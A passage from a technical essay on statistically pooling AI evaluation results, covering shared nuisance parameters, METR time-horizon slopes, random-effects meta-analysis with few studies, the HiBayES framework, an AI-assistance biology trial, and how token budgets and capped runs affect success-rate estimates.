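Lyons and Chapon illustrate the risk with an imaginary island. One team of anthropologists estimates that it has 10,000 ± 300 married men, and another estimates 9,000 ± 900 married women. Adding the estimates gives 19,000 ± 950 married people. If everyone is monogamous, the two true numbers are equal, and a weighted average gives 9,900 couples, or 19,800 ± 570 people. The smaller uncertainty comes entirely from the assumption. If there really are 1,000 more married men than women, the weighted estimate will be 800 too high on average. We could not detect this from the data, because a gap of 1,000 between the two counts is only about one standard error.

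The budget example has the same weakness. If the true slope is λ₁ in the low-budget study and λ₂ in the high-budget study, the joint fit has a bias of −0.75(λ₁ − λ₂). The slopes might differ because extra tokens help less once the model has plenty. If λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by 2 points per doubling, the estimate is on average 1.5 points too low, which is three times its stated standard error. Its 95% interval would then contain the true score only about 15% of the time.

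In general, if study j's true nuisance parameter differs from the common value by δⱼ, the bias in the quadratic case is

Σcⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)δⱼ / [Σaⱼ − (Σbⱼ)²/Σcⱼ]

The differences rⱼ − r̄ also determine how much information the joint fit gains. Sharing a parameter is therefore most dangerous when it adds the most information. If all the rⱼ are equal, sharing adds no information and does no harm.

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but imprecise one. In the example, the joint fit has a smaller mean squared error than pooled profiles when the true slopes differ by less than 2. At a difference of 2, both methods have a root mean squared error of 1.58, but the joint fit's standard error is only 0.50. The joint fit's interval therefore becomes unreliable at differences well below 2, where its estimate is still more accurate than the one from pooled profiles.

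As a compromise between one shared slope and two unrelated slopes, we can add a term to the log-likelihood that penalises differences between the slopes. If experience suggests that such slopes usually differ by about 1 point per doubling, we can give the difference a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimate becomes 40.3 with a standard error of 0.84. This standard error reflects the uncertainty better than 0.50, but the standard deviation of 1 is an assumption that four measurements can hardly check. Hahn (2019), in *An illustration of the risk of borrowing information via a shared likelihood*, constructs a case in which extra data make an inference worse solely because the prior for a nuisance parameter is wrong, even though the likelihood and the prior for the target are both correct.

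### Testing whether to share

We can also use the likelihood-ratio test of whether the three evaluators had one success rate to check whether the studies share a nuisance parameter λ. The larger model gives each study its own λ, so with K studies the test has K − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the invented scores, the best-fitting slopes with a common θ are 4.7 and 2.7. The test of equal slopes gives a statistic of 1.0 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.32, so most analysts would keep the shared slope. But the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 2, so the test would detect a true difference of 2 only about 17% of the time, and a difference that large would make the joint fit's interval unreliable. It is better to report the interval for the difference, from −1.9 to 5.9, and then recalculate the target with slopes that far apart.

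Another way to compare the models is held-out prediction, in which the analyst leaves out part of the data, fits both models to the rest, and checks which one predicts the missing results better. Small differences between the true slopes count against sharing a slope only if ignoring them makes the predictions worse. If ten tasks are near copies of each other, the analyst should leave them all out together, because predicting one from the other nine is too easy. Four measurements are far too few for this comparison, but METR's data on time horizons are large enough.

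### One slope for all AI systems

METR's model gives each AI system two parameters. For a task that takes a skilled person time t, the log-odds of success are

β(ln h − ln t)

where h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is its slope, which determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so a system with a shallow slope has an 80% horizon much shorter than its 50% horizon. For a reader who wants the 50% horizon, the slope is a nuisance parameter.

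METR's standard analysis fits each system separately, so each has its own slope. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, 2026) compared this with a single slope shared by all systems. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system usually attempts each task eight times. For each system and each family, Barry removed that system's attempts at the family's tasks, refitted the model and predicted the missing results. He scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood. On both measures, the shared slope predicted better than separate slopes and several other curve shapes. Barry also tried pulling the separate slopes towards their average, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, up to the limit where all systems have the same slope.

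This suggests that the slopes are similar enough for the noise in estimating each one to add more error than ignoring their differences would, but it does not prove that they are equal. The choice still has a large effect on the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of the systems METR had measured by March 2026. With its own slope, its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes. Working backwards from Barry's later adjustments to these estimates implies that a shared slope would give about 8.4 hours and 1 hour 36 minutes.

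Few tasks in the suite are long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and none takes more than 30 hours. The slope of its fitted curve therefore depends heavily on short tasks, where an occasional failure makes the curve much shallower. Barry demonstrated this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the record, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Other systems have horizons in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, so their slopes are better determined, and sharing the slope lets the fit for Opus 4.6 use that information.

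The value the slopes are pulled towards also matters. Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly contained a penalty that pulled all slopes towards zero. Correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

Errors in the task lengths complicate the comparison. Barry estimated their effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The adjusted 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes with its own slope and 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared one. Much of the original gap may therefore come from noisy task lengths, which affect the separate slope more. Barry warns against relying on these figures because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

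### One curve for all AI systems

Sharing a slope still assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to relax this assumption. Their simpler model, Model 1, gives system j the log-odds

αⱼ − βf(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the system's ability, and f is a flexible, increasing curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All 26 systems share β and f. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each system, and they predicted no better than a shared straight line. Apparently, determining the curve's shape takes more results than one system provides, and pooling all 26 systems provides enough.

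Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around f, and allows tasks in the same family to be easier or harder together. Repeated attempts at a task follow a beta-binomial distribution, which matters because 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test assumes independent attempts, so on these data it would exaggerate small differences between the systems' slopes.

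Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores: log-likelihood, squared error, and two that directly measure the quality of the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score under three weightings of tasks and families, for a total of 12 measures.

| Comparison | Result on the 12 measures |
|---|---|
| One shared slope against separate slopes | The shared slope is better on 11 |
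| Model 1 (shared curve) against one shared slope | Model 1 is better on all 12 |
| Model 2 (shared curve, task and family effects) against one shared slope | Model 2 is better on all 12 |

The one exception for the shared slope was the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. This exception matters to an analyst estimating that horizon, though a single reversal among 12 related measures could easily be chance. The 12 measures also use the same runs, so they are not 12 separate confirmations. For most individual systems, the improvement from Models 1 and 2 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence for these models comes mainly from the 26 systems taken together.

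The shared curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three shared models give almost the same results. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within Model 1, a higher αⱼ always means a longer horizon, so the shape of f affects the conversion into hours but not the ranking of systems.

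Held-out tests on these data check predictions for new task families of similar lengths, but not for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become unusually flat or steep beyond the present range. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a similar limit in forecasts of progress, where four models had almost the same leave-one-out scores on METR's data but disagreed strongly about future time horizons. The tests also do not check whether another organisation's harness would produce the same slope, because METR evaluated all the systems itself. An analyst should hold out one organisation's results at a time before sharing a slope between organisations, and hold out the largest budgets before extrapolating to a larger one.

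## Allowing the true value to differ between studies

The joint models described so far either gave a parameter the same value in every study or let it take unrelated values. The penalty on differences between the two budget slopes was a compromise between these extremes. A *random-effects model* applies the same compromise to the target quantity by assuming that each study has its own true value, drawn from a common distribution.

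### The random-effects likelihood

Let θⱼ be the true value in study j. The usual assumption is that the θⱼ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Variation between the true values, beyond chance, is called *heterogeneity*, and τ measures it. Nobody observes θⱼ, so the likelihood averages over all the values it could take:

L(μ, τ) = Πⱼ ∫ Lⱼ(θⱼ) · φ(θⱼ; μ, τ) dθⱼ

Here Lⱼ is study j's likelihood, φ is the normal density and Π denotes a product over the studies. Any of the curves from earlier sections can serve as Lⱼ, including the one for no successes in forty attempts. If each study provides only an estimate θ̂ⱼ with standard error sⱼ, and its likelihood is close to normal, the integral reduces to a normal density for θ̂ⱼ with mean μ and variance sⱼ² + τ².

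Suppose three more evaluators, F, G and H, compare an older AI system with a newer one. They use the same budget and harness, but each writes its own tasks. Their log odds ratios are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, each with a standard error of 0.3. As odds ratios, these are 1.3, 2.2 and 3.7.

At τ = 0 the three evaluators share one true value, and the likelihood reduces to the ordinary product. As τ grows, each result becomes less informative about the others. When τ is above 0, the model pulls each study's estimate towards the mean by a fraction sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + τ²), which statisticians call *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. With τ = 0.4 the fraction is 36%, so F's log odds ratio moves from 0.3 to 0.48 and H's from 1.3 to 1.12.

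### Three averages

An average of several studies can estimate at least three different quantities, which Stevens (2026) compares in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed*. Many textbooks call the traditional *common-effect* method "fixed effect". Rice, Higgins and Lumley proposed a different method called "fixed effects", with an s. It lets the true values differ without assuming a distribution for them, and estimates their average with the usual weights, 1/sⱼ².

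| Method | Assumption about the true values | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | All equal | What is the one true value? |
| Fixed effects (Rice, Higgins and Lumley) | None | What was the average in these studies, with more weight on the precise ones? |
| Random effects | Drawn from a common distribution | What is the mean of the distribution that these studies came from? |

For F, G and H, the common-effect and fixed-effects methods use the same formula, so both give an odds ratio of 2.2 with an interval from 1.6 to 3.1, but the result has a different interpretation under each. If the true values differ, the interval is still correct for the average over these three, but it is too narrow for the mean of a wider population of task sets.

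Stevens objects that the fixed-effects target depends on how precise the studies happened to be. Suppose the true log odds ratios are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3. With equal standard errors, the target is 0.8, an odds ratio of 2.2. If H had run four times as many tasks, its standard error would have halved and the target would have been 1.05, an odds ratio of 2.9, although neither AI system had changed. A reviewer who starts with a protocol cannot know these weights before finding the studies, so the data determine which quantity the review estimates.

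This is a serious objection for AI evaluations, where the number of runs often depends on what an evaluator can afford. But the analyst can avoid it by fixing the weights in advance, for example by weighting the three task sets equally. The result still describes only these studies, and computing it doesn't require an estimate of τ.

The random-effects method weights each study by 1/(sⱼ² + τ²), so the weights become more equal as τ increases. A study with a standard error of 0.1 has nine times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.3 when τ is zero, but only about one and a half times the weight when τ is 0.4. Stevens notes that small studies can therefore have much more influence than under a common-effect analysis. This is a drawback if evaluators published the small studies because their results were striking.

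### Estimating the spread from two to five studies

A random-effects analysis needs a value for τ, and each study provides only one observation for estimating it. Three evaluators with a thousand runs each therefore provide a sample of three. Two studies provide a single difference, which also includes the sampling error of both.

Suppose the true τ is 0.4 and each study has a standard error of 0.3. A common estimate of τ² subtracts the sampling variance, 0.09, from the observed variance of the estimates, and replaces a negative result with zero. The estimate is zero in 45% of collections of two studies, 30% of collections of three, 16% of collections of five and about 5% of collections of ten. Whenever it is zero, the analysis becomes a common-effect one without warning and gives the narrowest possible interval.

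For F, G and H, this estimate of τ is exactly 0.4, but the profile log-likelihood for τ stays within 1.92 of its peak from 0 to 1.17. This interval is rough with only three studies, but its width shows how imprecisely they estimate τ. All task sets would have the same true odds ratio if τ were 0, while the middle 95% of true odds ratios would span a factor of about 100 if τ were 1.17.

Underestimating the error within studies can also distort τ. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated AI evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. If a study's standard error ignores this extra variation, a random-effects model will attribute some of it to differences between studies.

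The choice of a normal distribution for the true values also matters. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust inference for the unification of confidence intervals in meta-analysis*, consider this assumption unrealistic when there are few studies, and offer a method that requires no particular distribution. However, they tested it on collections of 20, 60 and 100 studies, which doesn't establish that it works for three.

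### Simulations with few studies

In *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, Seide, Röver and Friede (2018) simulated clinical trials with two treatment groups and a yes-or-no outcome to find out how badly the standard methods perform in such small collections. They also collected 40 meta-analyses from a German health-technology institute. Of these, 21 contained only two studies and another ten contained three.

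The simulated collections had up to ten trials, in three designs: all trials of equal size, one trial ten times as large as the others, and one trial a tenth the size of the others. Heterogeneity ranged from none to very high, and the baseline event rate from 10% to 90%. The treatment had no average effect. Seide and colleagues simulated each combination 2,000 times and recorded the width of the 95% intervals and how often they contained the true value.

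They compared the following methods:

- the normal model above, with four ways to estimate τ and a normal interval that treats the estimate as known
- the same model with the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment, which rescales the standard error and uses the wider *t* distribution, or a modified version that prevents the adjustment from narrowing the interval
- models for the event counts themselves, with binomial or Poisson likelihoods
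- Bayesian versions of the normal model, which average over τ instead of fixing it.

With few studies and real heterogeneity, the unadjusted intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time under every non-Bayesian method. Unequal trial sizes made this worse. In the most extreme scenarios, coverage fell as low as 40%, even for some Bayesian intervals. The four estimators of τ performed similarly, and three of them are identical when there are only two studies.

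The adjustment improved coverage but sometimes made the intervals too wide to support any conclusion. For F, G and H, treating τ = 0.4 as known gives an interval for the odds ratio from 1.3 to 3.9, while the adjusted interval is from 0.6 to 7.7. The adjustment multiplies the standard error by 4.3 for three studies and 12.7 for two, instead of the usual 1.96.

Exact count likelihoods did not solve the problem. Their intervals tended to be slightly narrower than those of the other non-Bayesian methods, and one version failed to converge in 18% of the simulations on average. Better likelihoods for the individual trials help when events are rare, but τ must still be estimated from the same number of trials.

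Bayesian intervals were wider than the unadjusted ones and mostly had better coverage. They were usually much narrower than the adjusted ones, with exceptions for some risk ratios. Seide and colleagues regard them as a promising compromise. That seems right, but they chose priors wide enough for most of the heterogeneity they simulated, and coverage fell where heterogeneity was very large. An analyst with real data doesn't know whether the prior is wide enough.

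### Priors on the spread

A *weakly informative* prior excludes absurd values of a parameter without specifying it precisely. For τ, Seide and colleagues used *half-normal* priors, which are the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, the prior gives about 95% probability to values of τ below 1.0. At τ = 1.0, the middle 95% of true odds ratios span a factor of 50. A scale of 1.0 raises the 95% limit on τ to about 2.0, where they span a factor of about 2,500.

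The table shows results for F, G and H under several priors, with a flat prior for μ. The central estimate is an odds ratio of 2.2 in every row.

| Assumption about τ | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for a new task set |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 1.6 to 3.1 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 1.5 to 3.2 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 1.2 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 7.4 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 0.9 to 5.7 | 0.4 to 13.6 |

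The two wider priors are both reasonable, but only one gives an interval for the mean that excludes 1. With a scale of 0.1, the analysis is nearly a common-effect one. A report on so few studies should therefore give the result under several priors and state which one the analyst chose before seeing the data. An evaluator could base that choice on results from earlier AI systems that several organisations tested. The choice also depends on how the outcome is measured, because a spread of 0.5 is moderate for log-odds but very large for a success rate between 0 and 1.

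### The mean and the next study

The last column of the table contains *prediction intervals*, which describe the true value in a new study from the same distribution. If we knew τ, the 95% prediction interval would be

μ̂ ± 1.96 √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean. As studies accumulate, SE approaches zero and the interval for the mean shrinks to a point. The prediction interval never becomes narrower than about 1.96τ on each side, because more studies do not make task sets more alike.

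With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the newer system is better on average over task sets (interval for the mean 1.2 to 4.3), but it could well do worse on the next task set (prediction interval 0.7 to 7.4). The interval for the mean is the relevant one for a developer who wants the typical improvement, while a safety team worried about one unfamiliar kind of attack needs the prediction interval. The prediction interval is wider still if it has to cover the next evaluator's observed result, because that result will have its own sampling error.

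### Exchangeability and known differences

A random-effects model treats studies as *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a higher true value in one study than in another. Swapping the studies' labels would not change our predictions. F, G and H meet this condition if we know nothing about whose tasks favour the newer system.

Evaluators A, B and C do not meet the random-effects model's assumption that studies are exchangeable. They allowed 2.5M, 10M and 50M tokens per run, so anyone would have expected A's success rate to be the lowest. An analyst can still fit the model, and the standard calculation on the log-odds scale gives τ = 0.71 and a central success rate of 17.6%, with an interval from 7.5% to 36.0%. But 17.6% describes an imaginary population of protocols in which budgets like these three occur at random, even though the suitably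 wide interval makes the result look cautious. Two more evaluations of the AI system with 2.5M tokens would probably have lowered the central rate without changing the target, which is the rate with 50M tokens and harness 1.

The known difference belongs in the model as a *covariate*, a measured feature of each study that helps to predict its true value:

θⱼ = α + γxⱼ + uⱼ

In this model xⱼ is log₂(budget/50M), so α is the log-odds of success at 50M tokens and γ is the change in those log-odds per doubling of the budget. Only the remainder uⱼ is random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The studies now need to be exchangeable only after we account for their budgets.

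Three studies are too few for this model. Fitting a straight line uses two of the three results, which leaves one to estimate τ, and study C also used a different harness. It is more practical to vary the budget within a single study, where the tasks and harness stay the same, and to keep the random term for unexplained differences.

### The HiBayES framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, uses partial pooling for its evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework, which fits Bayesian models with several levels, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. The framework is designed to give usable estimates from small samples, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

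Their first example has two domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. In simplified form, the model is

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), with log-odds(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

and σ, which plays the part of τ, has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1. The estimated success rate is 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. Averaging over all 8,025 questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning.

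The midpoint gives the domains equal weight, so it is a different target quantity, although Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction of an overestimate. An analyst could get nearly the same number by averaging the two rates. The hierarchical model adds an interval for the overall score that reflects the disagreement between the domains, but two domains are too few to determine that interval without relying on the prior.

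The prior is tight, with a scale of 0.1 that puts 95% probability on σ being below 0.2, although the two domains differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. This barely affects the domain estimates when there are thousands of questions. But with 20 questions per domain, each log-odds would have a standard error of at least 0.45, and a σ of 0.1 would shrink the results at least 95% of the way to their mean. An evaluator who reuses the example's settings for a small agent test should check how much of the result comes from the prior.

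Another of the HiBayES examples separates known differences from random ones. Four AI models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with about ten attempts per task. Two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The log-odds of success are the sum of four terms:

AI model + difficulty level + γ · reasoning effort + task

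Reasoning effort enters as a covariate with its own slope, since more effort should help, and each task has a random effect. Most tasks were always solved or never solved, so Luettgau and colleagues also used a beta-binomial distribution for repeated attempts. This model had better estimated predictive accuracy than both a binomial model and a model without reasoning effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that more effort improved performance for some models.

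A later paper that uses the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when data are expensive, but a strong prior would also keep an estimate stable, even if it were wrong.

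### Novices in a biology laboratory

Partial pooling had a larger effect on the conclusions of a randomised trial of AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

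The primary outcome, chosen before the trial, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). Nine successes are too few to show either a benefit or its absence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

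The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues then fitted four Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. Cross-validation favoured a hierarchical model in which the effect of AI varies between tasks around a common mean and each participant has their own skill level.

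| Quantity | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | – |
| All three core tasks, hierarchical model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 78% |
| A new task and new participants, hierarchical model | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 86% |

The estimate for the core tasks moves from below 1 to above 1 because the model uses information from individual tasks. Cell culture alone had 95 successes, more than ten times as many as the full sequence. Both of the model's intervals include 1. Hong and colleagues state openly that they chose this analysis after the trial had produced fewer completions than expected. The other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

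The figure of 1.42 is based on the assumption that the five tasks are exchangeable and that the new task comes from the same distribution. The participants' chat records give a reason to doubt this. AI models provided usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. If AI helps with written procedures and not with sequence design, the model should include that difference as a covariate, though five tasks would hardly be enough to estimate its effect.

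The tasks also depended on each other. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully, so help with cell culture would let more of the AI group attempt it. A participant's general skill does not capture this dependence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from the effects of prerequisites, timing and participants' choice of tasks. The cross-validation does not resolve this either, because it left out individual results rather than whole tasks.

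Hong and colleagues conclude that the upper limit of 2.62 probably rules out larger effects on a typical task. That limit depends on the assumed distribution of effects and on the prior for its spread, because five tasks are too few to estimate the spread well. The limit is also specific to novices using AI models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A newer AI model that designs sequences correctly would differ from those models in a known direction, so it would not be a random draw from the distribution they estimated.

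## Combining studies with different budgets

Budget is a known difference between the studies and belongs in the model as a covariate, because an AI system with more tokens can correct more of its mistakes and try more approaches. Including it requires knowing how success changes with budget. Let the *success curve* F(t) be the probability that the system solves a task from the stated population using at most t tokens. A study that caps every run at c tokens measures one point on this curve, F(c). Evaluator A measured F(2.5M), Evaluator B measured F(10M), and the target is F(50M).

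### How much a larger budget adds

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post on joint work with the security firm Irregular. AISI measured success curves on its private cyber tasks, giving models up to 50M tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI considers its samples large enough to show this trend but too small to give precise rates. The post's example of a model that goes from 5% success at 2M tokens to 30% at 50M is hypothetical.

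A larger AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of task. It tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark included all 12. Six models attempted the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten runs per task. In half of these runs, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. The cyber data came from earlier AISI tests, in which ten models attempted 71 short hacking tasks and five attempted a simulated attack on a corporate network. Token caps ranged from 5M to 100M.

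For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues report the average gain when the budget rises from the largest typically used in published evaluations to their own cap. These budget ranges differ greatly in width, so the last column of the table gives the average gain per doubling.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → tested cap | Doublings | Mean gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
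| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 3.3 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5M | 6.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10M | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget over 600 times as large added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues also describe TerminalBench as having little headroom beyond typical budgets, but they extended its budget by only half a doubling. TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much per doubling as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only twelve of its problems. An analyst who needs a budget effect for cyber tasks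 should therefore take it from cyber tasks, not from an average over benchmarks.

The effect of budget also differs between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% time horizons on its short cyber tasks at several budgets. For the best current models, the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5M tokens to 14 hours at 50M. Older models gain less, so the trend among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which makes the horizon's doubling time more than a third shorter. An analyst who estimated the budget effect on last year's models would probably underestimate it for this year's.

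Differences in task length partly explain why evaluators can find different budget effects for the same model. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, and that a one-hour task takes millions of tokens. A small token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

The share of runs that reach the token cap is a poor guide to how much a larger cap would help. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports tests of two open models by government bodies from the UK, the European Union and Australia. The testers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), and ran each task ten times. Model E used up its 2.5M tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the cap to 5M had a negligible effect on its success rate. Repetition may explain this,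 since the transcripts show Model E repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs.

The target also has to specify how the system may use its budget. Fifty million tokens allow one long run or five runs of 10M each, and repeated attempts at a task help only if their outcomes vary. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two ways of using a fixed total. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten short runs succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath, the rates were 62.5% and 65.3%. The target in the running example is the success rate of a single run.

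### Re-scoring long runs at the smaller cap

If a study logged how many tokens each success took, we can calculate what its success rate would have been under any smaller cap by counting as successes only the runs that succeeded within that cap. AISI calculated its success curves this way from long runs.

Suppose B's eight successes came after 1.1M, 1.8M, 2.2M, 3.5M, 4.1M, 5.6M, 7.2M and 9.0M tokens. At a cap of 2.5M, only the first three count, so B's result becomes 3 of 40. This is close to A's 2 of 40, and both results now describe harness 1 with 2.5M tokens. If their tasks come from the same population, the combined result is 5 of 80, or 6.3%, with an interval from 2.3% to 13.0%, compared with 0.8% to 14.7% for A alone. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the success curve, but it can only convert results to a smaller budget, so it improves the estimate of F(2.5M) without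 providing one for F(50M).

Re-scoring assumes that, up to the smaller cap, the agent behaved as it would have if that cap had been in force. This is reasonable when the agent doesn't know its budget. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), for example, agents had a spending cap but were told nothing about it. An agent that knows it has 2.5M tokens may start with quick approaches and submit its best guess near the end. Re-scoring a 10M run would then underestimate the agent's success rate with 2.5M. The harness can also break the assumption, for example if it tells the agent to finish when 90% of the budget is gone. In a bridging run, B tests the assumption by repeating some of its tasks with a real cap of 2.5M and comparing the results with the re-scored ones.

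Differences in scoring rules can also make results hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. If the study with the smaller cap accepted only a final answer, the analyst needs to score the longer runs the same way before comparing them.

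Kassianik and colleagues re-scored runs on Cybench at a cap of $0.80 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, a drop of 18.8 percentage points (interval 10.3 to 29.1). GPT-5.5 fell by only 2.6 points because it solved most tasks cheaply. The intervals compare the same runs under both caps, so they do not include the variation that a second set of runs would add. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score did not change, and could not have, because its original cap was $0.75. Its result therefore does not show how a larger budget would affect its score.

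One comparison does not depend on re-scoring. DeepSeek v4 Flash investigated security incidents in separate sets of runs with caps of $2.10 and $4.20, and earned 73.0% and 73.9% of the available points, respectively. The interval for the difference is −4.9 to 6.9 points, which suggests that doubling the cap made little difference on those tasks. Validating re-scoring itself would require re-scoring the $4.20 runs at $2.10 and comparing them with the real $2.10 runs.

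Analysts can easily make two mistakes when combining re-scored results. The first is to treat the success rates at several caps as separate evidence. B's forty runs can give a rate at ten different caps, but adding the ten binomial log-likelihoods counts the same runs ten times. The second is to re-score runs above their own cap. Seah and colleagues describe a calculation that uses all runs from the 2.5M and 5M experiments to simulate limits up to 5M. If the 2.5M runs are included at a simulated limit of 4M, those stopped by the cap count as failures at 4M, even though they never had the extra 1.5M tokens. This flattens the curve above 2.5M. Seah and colleagues also compared the two experiments directly, so their conclusion about Model E does not depend on the simulation alone.

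### A likelihood for runs that hit the cap

A run that reached its cap of c tokens without success is censored. The system needed more than c tokens, but we don't know how many more, and perhaps no number would have been enough. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) therefore defines an agent's time to success as infinite if it never succeeds.

Let π be the share of tasks that the system would solve with an unlimited budget. Among those tasks, let G(t) be the proportion it solves within t tokens and g(t) the corresponding density. The success curve is then F(t) = πG(t), and π is its ceiling. Each run contributes one factor to the likelihood:

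- A success after t tokens contributes πg(t).
- A run stopped by a cap of c tokens contributes 1 − πG(c).

The second factor covers both the tasks that needed more tokens and the tasks that the system would never have solved. For independent runs, the log-likelihood is

Σ ln[πg(tᵢ)] + Σ ln[1 − πG(cᵢ)]

where the first sum is over the successes and the second over the capped runs. Nothing requires the caps to be equal, so A's runs and B's runs can go into the same formula. If an evaluator attempted each task several times, the runs are not independent, and the model also needs a random effect for each task.

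The method shares the assumption that agents do not pace themselves, because otherwise G would depend on the cap. It also assumes, as Lotan and colleagues state explicitly, that the cap is unrelated to the number of tokens a run would have needed, given what was known about the task beforehand. This holds if the evaluator fixes the cap for every run in advance, but not if the evaluator watches the runs and stops those that look hopeless. The stopped runs would probably have needed more tokens than the ones that continued, but the likelihood would treat them as ordinary unfinished runs and overestimate success at large budgets.

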